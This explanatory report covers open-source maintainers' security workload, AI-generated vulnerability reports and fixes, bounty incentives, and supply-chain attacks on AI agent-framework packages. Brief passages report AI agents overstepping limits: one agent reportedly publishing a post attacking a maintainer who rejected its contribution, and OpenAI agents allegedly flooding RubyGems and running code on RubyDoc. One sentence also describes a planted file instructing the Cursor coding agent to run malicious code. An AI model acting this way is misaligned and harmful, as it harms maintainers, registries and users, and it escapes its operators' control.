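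## Whether maintainers have the time and the incentive to do security work

Half of PHP's eight-week embargo passed before anyone began work on the fix. Any project can have a similar delay if nobody has time to handle a report. Maintainers have little reason to make time, because strangers get nearly all the benefit of their work.

Suppose a flaw in a free tool server would cost each of its 2,000 users $20 on average, and the maintainer would need 15 hours to fix it. At $100 an hour, the fix costs $1,500 and saves the users $40,000. But the maintainer, as one of those users, saves only $20. The users could cover the cost by paying 75 cents each, but most won't because they get the fix whether they pay or not.

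Maintainers have a much stronger incentive to add features than to fix security problems. New features attract users, who bring reputation, job offers or investment. Security fixes rarely attract anyone, because users can't see the attacks they prevented.

This problem is older than AI scanners. According to *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024), some maintainers didn't use their code-hosting platform's security features because they hadn't heard of them or thought them unnecessary. Some ignored vulnerability reports, even though their projects had been vulnerable before.

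### Volunteers, start-ups, foundations and vendors

Security work puts a personal strain on volunteers, who do most of the checking and fixing for JavaScript software, as Gascón (2026) points out in *Newsletter #017*. He works with the team that assigns CVE identifiers for the OpenJS Foundation, whose projects include Node.js and the web toolkit Express. The team published 146 CVEs between January and late October, compared with three in all of 2025. From 17 September to 6 October it stopped security work so that people could rest. No emergency arose during the break, but that was partly luck. Two weeks later, Node.js had to release a fix for a flaw that let attackers run code remotely.

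Security work can earn contributors a reputation if a project's leaders notice it. Vincent Koc told GitHub that he tried to get Steinberger's attention through security work after Steinberger had ignored him. Koc is now chief architect at the OpenClaw Foundation.

A start-up has to show its investors growth, and work on access checks takes developers' time away from new features. Paying customers give it some reason to do security work, but at a company like Browser Use that reason is stronger for the hosted service than for the free library.

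Foundation employees receive the same salary whether they write features or fix flaws, so they lose no pay by doing security work. The foundation has to decide how much of their time to reserve for it. Donors can see popularity more easily than safety, which may lead the foundation to put features first.

Large vendors have permanent security teams and customers with contracts, but they can fall behind too. A ProPublica investigation, republished by Techdirt, describes a meeting at Microsoft in May 2026. In April alone, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. Microsoft's free agent frameworks probably compete with products like SharePoint for security engineers.

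### OpenClaw's queue and its defaults

About six months after OpenClaw began, its maintainers were dealing with thousands of issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Josh Lehman told GitHub that some contributors had opened several hundred each, using automated systems that searched the project's issues for anything to work on. Steinberger calls the results "prompt requests".

Some of these contributions were useful. Koc said many of the accepted first-time changes came from people who weren't developers and had a specific problem to solve. The maintainers often rewrite a promising change themselves instead of sending it back, which is generous to newcomers but gives the maintainers more work.

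OpenClaw contributors had badges showing how many of their changes the project had accepted, and the maintainers treated a high number as a sign that a contributor could be trusted. People began copying other contributors' pull requests to earn badges. The copying is a security risk as well as a nuisance, because whoever attacked xz-utils had to win a maintainer's trust first. OpenClaw's maintainers now look for screenshots of tests and transcripts of the contributor's conversation with a coding agent. Faking these takes more effort than copying a change, but agents will probably make that easy too.

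Users also complained when the maintainers tightened the default restrictions on the agent's workspace, but looser restrictions made security incidents more likely. Steinberger called finding a default that is both convenient and safe "a hard game".

User complaints are a biased guide to how strict security settings should be. Users can complain to OpenClaw as soon as a restriction makes a task fail, but they never find out when one protects them from a prompt injection. Maintainers therefore mostly hear arguments from users for looser settings. OpenClaw could get better evidence by giving its strict configuration to a random share of new users who agree to take part, then counting how many tasks fail and how many people loosen the settings.

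### From bad reports to too many good ones

Older projects have better records of how security reports have changed, but these records are only a point of comparison for agent frameworks, which are newer and have different kinds of users.

curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began paying for vulnerability reports through the company HackerOne in April 2019. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. Many were AI-written descriptions of flaws that didn't exist. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that payments would stop on 31 January. The project's explanation, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, was that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

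Fewer than one in 20 reports to curl were valid, so its team had to read at least 20 reports to find each real flaw. Robinson of OpenSSF told Axios that a report can take a maintainer two to eight hours. At that rate, finding each real flaw would take at least 40 to 160 hours. Invented reports are probably quicker to dismiss, but even a quarter of that time would be 10 to 40 hours.

curl moved its reports to GitHub when the bounty ended. In *curl security moves again* (2026), a post from late February, the project called that move a mistake and went back to HackerOne, still without paying.

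The reports then improved. By October, Stenberg (2026) was describing "high quality in large volumes" in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. He named more than 25 other projects under the same pressure, including Firefox, Django and Python. Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones because the maintainer has to understand the code and decide whether a real bug is also a vulnerability. Stenberg estimates that this takes hours to days per report.

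The nearly eightfold rise in OpenSSL's security messages and Torvalds's complaint about duplicates fit the same pattern. Robinson told Poireault that the shift from poor reports to an excess of genuine ones came in spring 2026, when programmes such as Glasswing launched. Curl had ended its bug bounty shortly before, so its experience can't show how much of the improvement came from that change.

### What is known about agent projects

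No agent framework appears to publish a monthly count of its security reports. The best public figures on workload come from Pi, an open-source coding agent, and cover contributions of every kind. In *Building Pi With Pi*, Pi developer Armin Ronacher counted 3,145 issues and pull requests from outsiders in 90 days.

Pi automatically closes anything from a contributor it hasn't approved, and maintainers can reopen it later. Pi closed 2,504 of the 3,145 this way. Maintainers reopened 17% of those, or 26% if we include issues they fixed or otherwise used without reopening. They eventually accepted 60 of the 714 pull requests that Pi had closed this way, or about 8%.

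Automatic closing saves time for ordinary bugs, but it would be risky for security reports. About 650 of the closed items turned out to be useful, and a project that never went back to its closed items would have missed them. Ronacher also found that a confident but wrong diagnosis misleads the coding agent he uses to investigate the bug. He would rather have the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened instead and the exact error.

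Agent software causes some of this work. Ronacher lists OpenClaw installations among the sources of low-quality issues, and Axios reports that OpenClaw lets almost anyone send an agent to search projects for flaws and submit reports. Rejecting an agent's work can also be unpleasant. An agent reportedly published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, after he turned down its contribution.

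GitHub had reviewed 629 OpenClaw advisories by late September. If OpenClaw accepted 13% of the reports it received, as LangChain had by December, it would have received about 4,800 reports. Reading them at one to eight hours each would have taken three to 26 people working full time since the project began. This is only an estimate, and OpenClaw's real acceptance rate may be quite different, but six part-time or full-time security maintainers could manage a workload only in the lower part of that range, before fixing anything.

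### Ninety-nine checked reports

GitHub has tried to reduce maintainers' workload. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes pinned comments, a banner that discourages empty replies and faster display of large pull requests. These changes save maintainers minutes, while a single vulnerability report can take them a day. GitHub has also promised features that reduce low-quality private vulnerability reports.

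A pilot called Codename MDASH has saved maintainers more time. Microsoft's security model scanned six projects and produced thousands of findings, which GitHub and Microsoft reduced to 99 private reports, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The six were the agent framework AutoGPT, FastMCP (a toolkit for building MCP servers), Express, the web server Caddy, the image program ImageMagick and the Java networking library Netty. All had taken part in GitHub's security fund.

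商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates from the model's findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. They spent about two days on each project.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release. 商傳媒 does not give the number of reports that maintainers accepted or rejected, or separate results for AutoGPT and FastMCP. Some of the other 44 reports may have been wrong, and some may not yet have been dealt with. The 41 unreleased fixes are a concern if they are already visible in public code.

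Maintainers found the format helpful. One from ImageMagick said that reading and understanding a report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour before repair can start, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient. A Netty maintainer said that the hard part is now fixing flaws, which depends entirely on the maintainers' limited time. Stenberg, by contrast, finds that the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the flaw. The same few people confirm and fix flaws, so a project gains from help with either task.

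MDASH moved much of the work to Microsoft. The researchers spent about one hour per report if the two days refer to one person's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked for two days on each project. That range is close to the one to eight hours that OpenSSF expects a maintainer to spend on a review. But Microsoft pays its researchers, and it also benefits from the work, since it announced a new version of its security model alongside the results.

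### Fixes written with AI

AI tools can also write the fixes. In November, Segal and colleagues published a search for signs of coding agents in the code changes that GitHub's security advisories cite. They found 469 valid cases among 35,774 reviewed advisories. In 448 of those cases, somebody had explicitly credited an AI tool, most often Claude. Only 38 of the 469 advisories came out before 2026. From July to September, such cases made up 6% to 10% of each month's advisories.

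Maintainers seem to use AI to fix serious vulnerabilities as well as minor ones. About 53% of the 469 advisories were rated high or critical, compared with 50% of other advisories from the same months. The true number of AI-assisted repairs is probably higher, since credits can disappear when a maintainer combines several changes into one.

The search found no clear gain in speed from AI. GitHub reviewed the AI-assisted advisories after an average of 22 days and the others after about 19. But that period begins when the advisory is published, so it mostly reflects how long advisories wait in GitHub's queue. To learn whether AI helps maintainers fix flaws faster, researchers would have to measure the time from the private report to the fix.

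Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, identified 675 security-related pull requests among 33,596 that coding agents had made to projects with more than 100 stars. Maintainers had accepted 52% of the 675, rejected 32% and left the rest open. The researchers then ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, on each project before and after the change. They found that 104 of the changes (15%) added at least one new warning.

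Their breakdown by tool and outcome suggests reviewers were not catching these problems. About 51 of the 354 accepted changes had a new warning (14%), as did about 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). Some warnings were probably false alarms, and more than a third concerned slow text-matching patterns, which are usually less serious than flaws that let an attacker run code. The agents also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much better. Still, maintainers should scan an AI-written security fix before accepting it, which takes little time.

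Maintainers can also receive more good changes than they can manage. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, a developer recounts leaving the coding agent Jules running on two of his own projects while he was on a cruise. He came home to more than 120 pull requests, which contained about five different changes, resubmitted each day. Jules had found real problems, but none of its fixes was quite right.

### What different payments reward

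Someone who wants to pay for security work can choose among several arrangements, and each encourages different behaviour:

| Arrangement | What it rewards | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for finding a flaw | Valid reports | Many weak reports and few fixes |
| Bounty for fixing a flaw | Accepted changes | Hasty or copied changes |
| Salary | Whatever the employer asks for | Features may crowd out security |
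| Paid response time | Answers before a deadline | Quick rejections |
| Donated engineers | Work that the lender finds useful | The lender can withdraw them |

Bounties for discovery made sense when finding a flaw took a skilled person days. A reporter gains from sending a report if pB > c, where p is the chance that the project accepts it, B is the bounty and c is the cost of producing it. With a $1,000 bounty and a 5% chance of acceptance, a report earns $50 on average. Someone who needed a day to write a report would not have bothered for that amount, but someone whose agent produces one for $1 will send hundreds, and the maintainers have to read them.

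If reporters had to put down a refundable deposit D and lost it whenever the project rejected the report, sending a report would pay only if pB > c + (1 − p)D. In the same example, a deposit of about $52 would remove the profit. According to LeadDev, when people suggested deposits for curl, Stenberg objected that they went against the openness of open-source projects. A deposit would also deter honest researchers who aren't sure that a bug is a vulnerability, or who can't spare the money.

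Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, has a more basic objection to rewarding discovery. He used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, and he taught new members that they owed researchers a prompt answer and public credit in return for rare knowledge and secrecy. He thinks neither the knowledge nor the secrecy is worth much now that maintainers and attackers can run the same models. The scarce work is deciding which findings are real, and an outsider can't help with that unless the maintainers already trust them.

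Cost figures support him. Stenberg's slides quote the company Contrast Security as saying that a scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer review them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells security tools, but the 30-minute figure is lower than most estimates from maintainers.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which did not depend on bounties, has found flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who counted 5,276 distinct flaws as validated in Anthropic's public ledger. Of these, only 217, or about 4%, were marked as fixed. Maintainers had received another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed, and Anthropic had not yet reported the remaining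 193. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger, but only 15 more fixes appeared.

The ledger probably misses some repairs, since Anthropic had counted 733 CVE or GitHub identifiers by the same date, and projects usually publish those with a fix. Many of the reports were also recent. But curl's results suggest that incomplete records are only part of the problem. Stenberg received 45 reports through Glasswing and had examined 34 by 6 November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

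Anthropic has acknowledged that it doesn't have enough people to check its findings. In October it launched a scanner that maintainers can request, but they have to check the results themselves. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. This approach is reasonable for a project with spare engineers, but Garrity complains that it shifts the checking onto the people Glasswing promised to help.

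Bounties are still useful for finding difficult flaws that public models miss. A project could run a good scanner itself and pay outsiders only for serious flaws that the scanner did not report. This would give researchers a reason to do work that maintainers can't easily do themselves, without rewarding anyone for forwarding a scanner's output.

Stenberg says that reports rarely contain fixes. Paying for fixes might encourage more of them, but it would also attract copying. People copied when OpenClaw awarded badges for accepted changes, and money would attract more of this. A safer bounty would pay only after the fix had appeared in a release and the original attack no longer worked, with part of the money going to the maintainer who reviewed it.

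Salaries suit most security work better, because somebody has to read the reports whether or not they are valid. The employer should reserve a fixed share of the person's time for security, or urgent features will take up that time. A contract that sets a response time gives companies more certainty, but a maintainer can meet the deadline by rejecting difficult reports, so the contract should also let the reporter appeal.

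Organizations such as Akrites' members lend engineers with skills that a small project could not afford, but these engineers will mostly work on software their employers run.

### A comparison on equal budgets

Funders could compare these arrangements by what they pay for each flaw that users no longer have. A simple measure is:

cost per fix = (money paid + hours worked without pay × hourly rate) / fixes released

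A fix should count only if the original attack fails against the released version. Unpaid hours should also be counted, because a bounty program's spending doesn't include the time volunteers lose when it brings them too many reports.

Based on MDASH, the researchers' time would cost roughly $10,000 to $67,000 at $100 an hour, or $700 to $4,800 for each of the 14 fixes released by mid-November. These estimates exclude computing costs and the maintainers' own hours. The cost per fix will fall as more of the 55 fixes reach users.

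A proper comparison of ways to support maintainers would need about 60 agent projects with similar numbers of users and open reports. Researchers would give each project the same budget for a year and choose at random whether it funds a discovery bounty, a part-time salary, a response contract or a donated engineer. They would record the hours that maintainers spent, the time from each valid report to an installable release, and how many maintainers were still active at the end. They should also have an outside team search every project for flaws before and after the year, since a project could otherwise look good by discouraging reports.

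If the bounty projects released more fixes for the same total cost, Valsorda would be wrong about where the shortage lies, and curl's trouble would be a warning about badly designed bounties. If the salaried projects did better, funders should hire people to check and fix reported bugs before paying for another scan. The results could also differ by project size. A large project like OpenClaw might benefit most from donated specialists, while the maintainer of a small tool server might need only a few paid hours a week.

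## Whether a well-kept project is safe from its dependencies and package accounts

Paying maintainers improves the code they look after, but an agent framework also runs code from many other people. One of its dependencies may contain an unfixed flaw. An attacker may steal a publishing account, or break into the system that builds releases, and publish a malicious version under a trusted name. A browser tool may also include a browser engine that is months old, even when the tool's own code is well maintained.

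Updating removes ordinary flaws, but it can also install a malicious release, so advice that helps with one problem can make the other worse.

Many users also don't know what they have installed, because dependencies have their own dependencies. On 14 July 2026, an attacker republished five versions of packages for AsyncAPI, a format for describing how services exchange messages, within about 90 minutes. Microsoft, which investigated, points out that other packages install one of these packages automatically, so developers could receive the malicious version without having chosen AsyncAPI.

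### What one framework installs

Microsoft's Agent Framework shows how far this goes. The PyPI package called agent-framework contains almost no code itself. It is a metapackage, which installs the framework's core and a set of connectors to models, databases and other services. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* lists ten packages whose newer versions Microsoft decided to accept in a single update:

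| Owner | Packages | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI | 3 | Connecting to each company's models |
| Oracle, Redis and the DuckDB project | 3 | Storing and searching data |
| Microsoft | 1 | Connecting to its Azure AI service |
| Ollama | 1 | Running models on the user's own machine |
| The Monty project | 1 | Running Python code written by a model |
| The Tenacity project | 1 | Repeating requests that fail |

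This list is incomplete, and the same notes mention another dependency, the web library HTTPX. Even so, anyone who used all of these connectors would be trusting at least nine outside projects to protect their own publishing accounts. Microsoft accepts a range of versions for each package, so users can receive a fix or a malicious release without waiting for Microsoft to approve it.

The number of packages a project depends on can also understate how much outside code it relies on. Playwright needs few other packages, but it installs a complete browser, which contains millions of lines of code.

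### Two malicious releases in 33 minutes

At 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, an attacker uploaded version 1.26.1 of agent-framework to PyPI. Developers download the package about 192,000 times a month. The new version included a credential-stealing program that ran whenever Python started, so it also affected people who had installed the framework but never used it. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* points out that applications built on the framework kept working normally, so users saw no sign of the attack.

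Read (2026) reports in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* that the program collected passwords and keys for Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, GitHub, OpenAI and several package registries. It read up to 60 credential files and the settings of up to 300 other running programs. On Azure machines, it also requested new access tokens, which are temporary keys that a cloud service issues to software. Build servers, the machines that automatically test and package a company's code, hold many of these keys. A stolen registry key could let the attacker publish malicious versions of the victim's software.

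Security companies found the release with automated scanners. One of them, whose *agent-framework compromised* describes the attack, is Endor Labs, which detected each version within three minutes. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) gives the times of its own alerts, and Cornelißen (2026), in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*, gives the times at which PyPI blocked the downloads:

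| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:35 | The attacker publishes version 1.26.1 |
| By 20:38 | Endor Labs detects it |
| 20:57 | SafeDep flags it |
| 21:06 | PyPI quarantines it |
| 21:08 | The attacker publishes version 1.26.2 |
| 21:12 | SafeDep flags it |
| 21:16 | PyPI quarantines it |

The first version was therefore available for 31 minutes and the second for eight. At the usual rate of about 4.4 downloads a minute, the two would have been downloaded roughly 170 times, sometimes by scanners. Nobody has published the actual number. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service, and Read confirmed that the service had captured at most 50 transmissions. One machine could have sent several, but a single transmission from a build server might contain the keys to a company's whole cloud account.

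The malicious releases differed from genuine ones in ways a scanner could detect. Microsoft had published every recent version as two files, but the attacker uploaded only one. The file for 1.26.1 was more than 50% larger than its predecessor, and Microsoft's GitHub repository had no matching release. The attacker had probably built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly.

How the attacker gained permission to upload is still unknown. PyPI's public page listed two maintainers for the package, Microsoft's account and one created on the day of the attack. SafeDep thinks the new account probably uploaded both versions, but only PyPI's upload log could confirm this, and neither PyPI nor Microsoft had released the log when SafeDep wrote. According to KBY Technologies, The Register suggested that someone had taken over an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, but KBY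 found no confirmation.

A day after the attack, the new account could still publish to agent-framework and five related packages. It had not released anything else, and it had no access to the package that holds the framework's core code. But PyPI had twice removed a malicious release without removing the account that could publish another. The attacker replaced the first one in two minutes. When a registry confirms that a release is malicious, it should freeze the whole project until the owner has checked every account. This would have prevented the second release with almost no downside.

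### Microsoft's response

Microsoft first told The Register that it had made some repositories private while it investigated. Eight days after the attack, it published a fuller statement, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026). Taylor apologised for closing the framework's GitHub repository, called the closure a necessary precaution, and confirmed that somebody had uploaded both versions "without authorization". Microsoft gave no date for reopening the repository.

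There was still no date on 1 December, when Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that, according to Microsoft, the attack had affected only the metapackage and not the other Python packages, the .NET version or the older Semantic Kernel. Microsoft advised affected companies to rebuild their systems and replace any credentials that the malicious program could have reached. Rebuilding is safer than uninstalling because Python's standard installer starts Python, which would run the malicious program again.

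Closing the repository was cautious and may well have been right, but for at least a week outsiders couldn't read the current code there, propose fixes or file reports through GitHub. Researchers could still write to Microsoft's security team, an option that most smaller projects could not offer.

### What a wealthy owner did and didn't provide

This was the second attack of its kind on a Microsoft package in six months, which suggests that money isn't enough to protect a project. In May, somebody used a stolen key to upload three malicious versions of durabletask within 35 minutes. Durabletask is a Microsoft library for long automated tasks, and StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, puts the library's downloads at more than 400,000 a month. SafeDep found no evidence linking the two attacks.

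The similarity between the two cases is more troubling than a link between them would be. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* notes that no release of durabletask, genuine or malicious, had a signed record showing where it was built. Users had no reliable way to tell Microsoft's uploads from the attacker's. Six months later, the last genuine release of agent-framework had no such record either. Producing one is cheap for most projects, so a lack of money can't explain the omission.

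StepSecurity reports that in June, between the two PyPI attacks, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories after an attacker broke in through the same contributor's account as in May. One planted file contained instructions for the AI coding agent Cursor to run malicious code during project setup. Either Microsoft had not fully locked the attacker out in May, or the attacker had got in again. *For the 2nd time in weeks, Microsoft packages laced with credential stealer* reports that Microsoft was also slow to warn users and at first said only that it was investigating "potential malicious content".

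A large company has far more packages, employees and stored keys than a weekend project, and an attacker needs only one that somebody forgot. After an attack, Microsoft still has the money to pay investigators and help customers. But outside companies found the November releases, and PyPI, which belongs to the non-profit Python Software Foundation, removed them. Alpha-Omega's grants had helped pay for the foundation's work on detecting malware. That is a good reason to fund registries, which protect both rich and poor projects.

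### The attack on Mistral's library

Attackers can also reach an agent framework through a package it depends on. In May, somebody published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python library for using Mistral AI's models. Tom's Hardware quotes a notice from Microsoft, which was investigating version 2.4.6 on 12 May. The attacker had added code that downloaded a second program and ran it on Linux machines.

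Microsoft's framework uses Mistral's library in its Mistral connector. A developer could therefore choose the framework carefully, check every line Microsoft wrote and still install the malicious code. It is unclear whether anyone received it through the framework, which would depend on the versions the connector accepted at the time.

The Mistral code ran only when a program loaded the library, so a company could have ruled out some machines by checking whether any program had used it. In November, companies had to treat every machine with the package installed as exposed, because the code ran whenever Python started.

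One attack can also supply the credentials for another. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, attackers stole credentials on 11 May from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools. A week later they used them to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, a code editor extension, through a verified publisher's account. The same group attacked durabletask. An attacker may therefore target a volunteer's small package mainly to get the keys on its maintainer's computer.

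### Old engines in browser tools

Attackers can learn from a public Chromium fix how to target older copies, so a browser engine can become dangerous without anyone stealing anything. Playwright installs a browser build matched to its own version. Unlike an everyday browser, that copy is not updated until somebody installs a newer Playwright.

Google releases a fix, and Microsoft then includes the new build in a Playwright release. If a tool pins its Playwright version, its maintainers have to accept that release. Finally, whoever runs the tool has to install the update, which on a server usually means rebuilding a packaged copy of the whole system.

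As an illustration, suppose that Playwright updates its browser engine every 30 days and that users install each release 20 days later, the median delay Sysdig reported for patches in general. An engine fix would reach users after 35 days on average, with 15 days until the next Playwright release and 20 more until installation. If users got Playwright through another project that also released monthly, the average would rise to 50 days. An urgent release would shorten the wait.

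Anyone who runs a browser tool can measure how long Google's security fixes take to reach their server. They need to record the server's browser engine version each day and look up when Google first published a version with each fix. Browser Use and Microsoft could publish the same figure for every release.

Some users can avoid most of the wait for engine updates by having Playwright or OpenClaw control the ordinary Chrome already on their computer, which updates itself. But a new Chrome version occasionally breaks the automation, which is why projects match the library and browser versions. A company that hosts browsers can test a new engine once and install it for every customer, while people who run the free library have to test and install it themselves.

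### Which safeguards would have worked

Short-lived publishing credentials help protect against stolen keys. A project registers its build service with the registry. For each release, the registry gives the service a key that expires within minutes, so nobody has to store a permanent key that a thief could use months later. This would probably have stopped the durabletask attack if Microsoft had also cancelled its old keys. It might not have stopped the November attack, because a new account with permission to publish could create its own key. To prevent that, the registry would also have to refuse uploads from anywhere except the registered build service.

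An attacker who is inside the build system when it issues a short-lived key can still use that key. The credentials stolen from TanStack were short-lived, and the second agent-framework release tried to obtain similar ones from GitHub's build service.

Signed build records, often called attestations, identify the source code and build service that produced a file. They protect users only if projects sign every release and installers reject unsigned ones. If Microsoft and its users had taken both steps, an installer could have rejected the November files immediately. As with short-lived keys, an attacker who controls the real build service can produce a valid record for malicious code.

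Whoever builds on the software is responsible for fixing the versions they install. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* explains that projects that accepted any version from 1.26 upwards could pick up the malicious releases automatically, and advises users to fix the version at 1.26.0. That would have kept out both releases, but malicious code could still have arrived through other packages. Version 1.26.0 automatically installs four of the other packages that the new account could publish to, and accepts any release of them below version 2.0. A company therefore needs a lock file, which records the exact version and digital fingerprint of every package, including those that other packages install.

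Fewer dependencies would also have helped. The new account couldn't publish to the framework's core package, so developers who had installed only the core and the one or two connectors they needed would not have received either malicious release. Framework maintainers can encourage this by making the smallest installation the default.

A software bill of materials, or list of components, lets a company find out in minutes whether it installed a bad version, but it doesn't stop an attack. The list has to cover each build, because many build servers exist for only a few minutes and leave nothing to inspect afterwards.

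| Safeguard | Who must act | durabletask, May | Agent Framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived publishing keys | Project and registry | Probably effective | Only if the registry refused other uploads |
| Signed build records | Project, registry and installers | Effective if installers checked | Effective if installers checked |
| Lock file | Whoever builds on the package | Effective until the next update | Effective until the next update |
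| One-day wait | Whoever installs it | Probably effective | Effective |
| Fewer dependencies | Framework maintainers and developers | Effective only for people who didn't need it | Effective for users of the core alone |
| List of components | Whoever runs the software | Faster clean-up | Faster clean-up |

The checks that EU law will require of manufacturers would have added little protection on the evening of 17 November, because a vulnerability database would not yet have listed a release uploaded ten minutes earlier.

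### How long to wait before updating

Lock files and waiting periods keep old code in place, including code with known flaws. For example, locking Playwright's version also locks its browser version.

These cases suggest that a short wait before updating gives most of the protection of a longer one. PyPI removed each malicious November release within 31 minutes, so a company that waited two hours before each update would have avoided both. The first scan for the PraisonAI flaw and the first attack on Langflow each came more than three hours after the advisory. If a fix had been available with each advisory, the company could still have installed it in time. Datadog's recommended one-week wait would add protection only against malware that takes more than two hours to find.

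Malware can still be discovered if everybody waits to install new releases, because scanners can examine files that nobody has installed, as SafeDep's did with the November files. Registries could use such scans to protect users who never set a waiting period. If PyPI had held new releases for 30 minutes and let approved scanners examine them first, Endor Labs' alert would have come 27 minutes before the first malicious version became available. PyPI would need staff to judge the alerts, and false alarms would annoy maintainers, but half an hour is a small delay compared with the weeks that many users take to update.

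Shortening the wait before installing security fixes is risky because an attacker can label a malicious release as an urgent fix. Users can safely skip the wait only if they can check that the release came from the project's own build service. In November, they couldn't have checked this even for a genuine release of Microsoft's framework. Signed records of where releases were built are therefore valuable beyond their effect on any single attack, because they let users install real fixes quickly.

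### OpenAI's agents and RubyGems

AI developers can create work for package registries as well as help them. In September 2026, researchers linked OpenAI's agents to more than 2,000 package submissions to RubyGems, the registry for the programming language Ruby. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Agents Linked to 2,000 RubyGems Packages, Alleged RubyDoc RCE* (2026), the researchers also alleged that the agents had run code on RubyDoc, a site that publishes documentation for Ruby packages.

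Checking 2,000 submissions at five minutes each would take one person about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Automated checks would shorten that, but somebody still has to decide whether any package is dangerous and what to delete. Registry staff can't tell at first whether a flood of strange packages comes from an attacker or a badly supervised agent, so they have to treat both the same way.

It costs a company less to stop its agents from flooding a public package registry than it costs the registry to clean up afterwards. The company can give the agents a private copy of the registry to practise on and require a person to approve anything they publish in public. If the agents flood a public registry anyway, the company should identify the packages itself and pay for the hours spent removing them.
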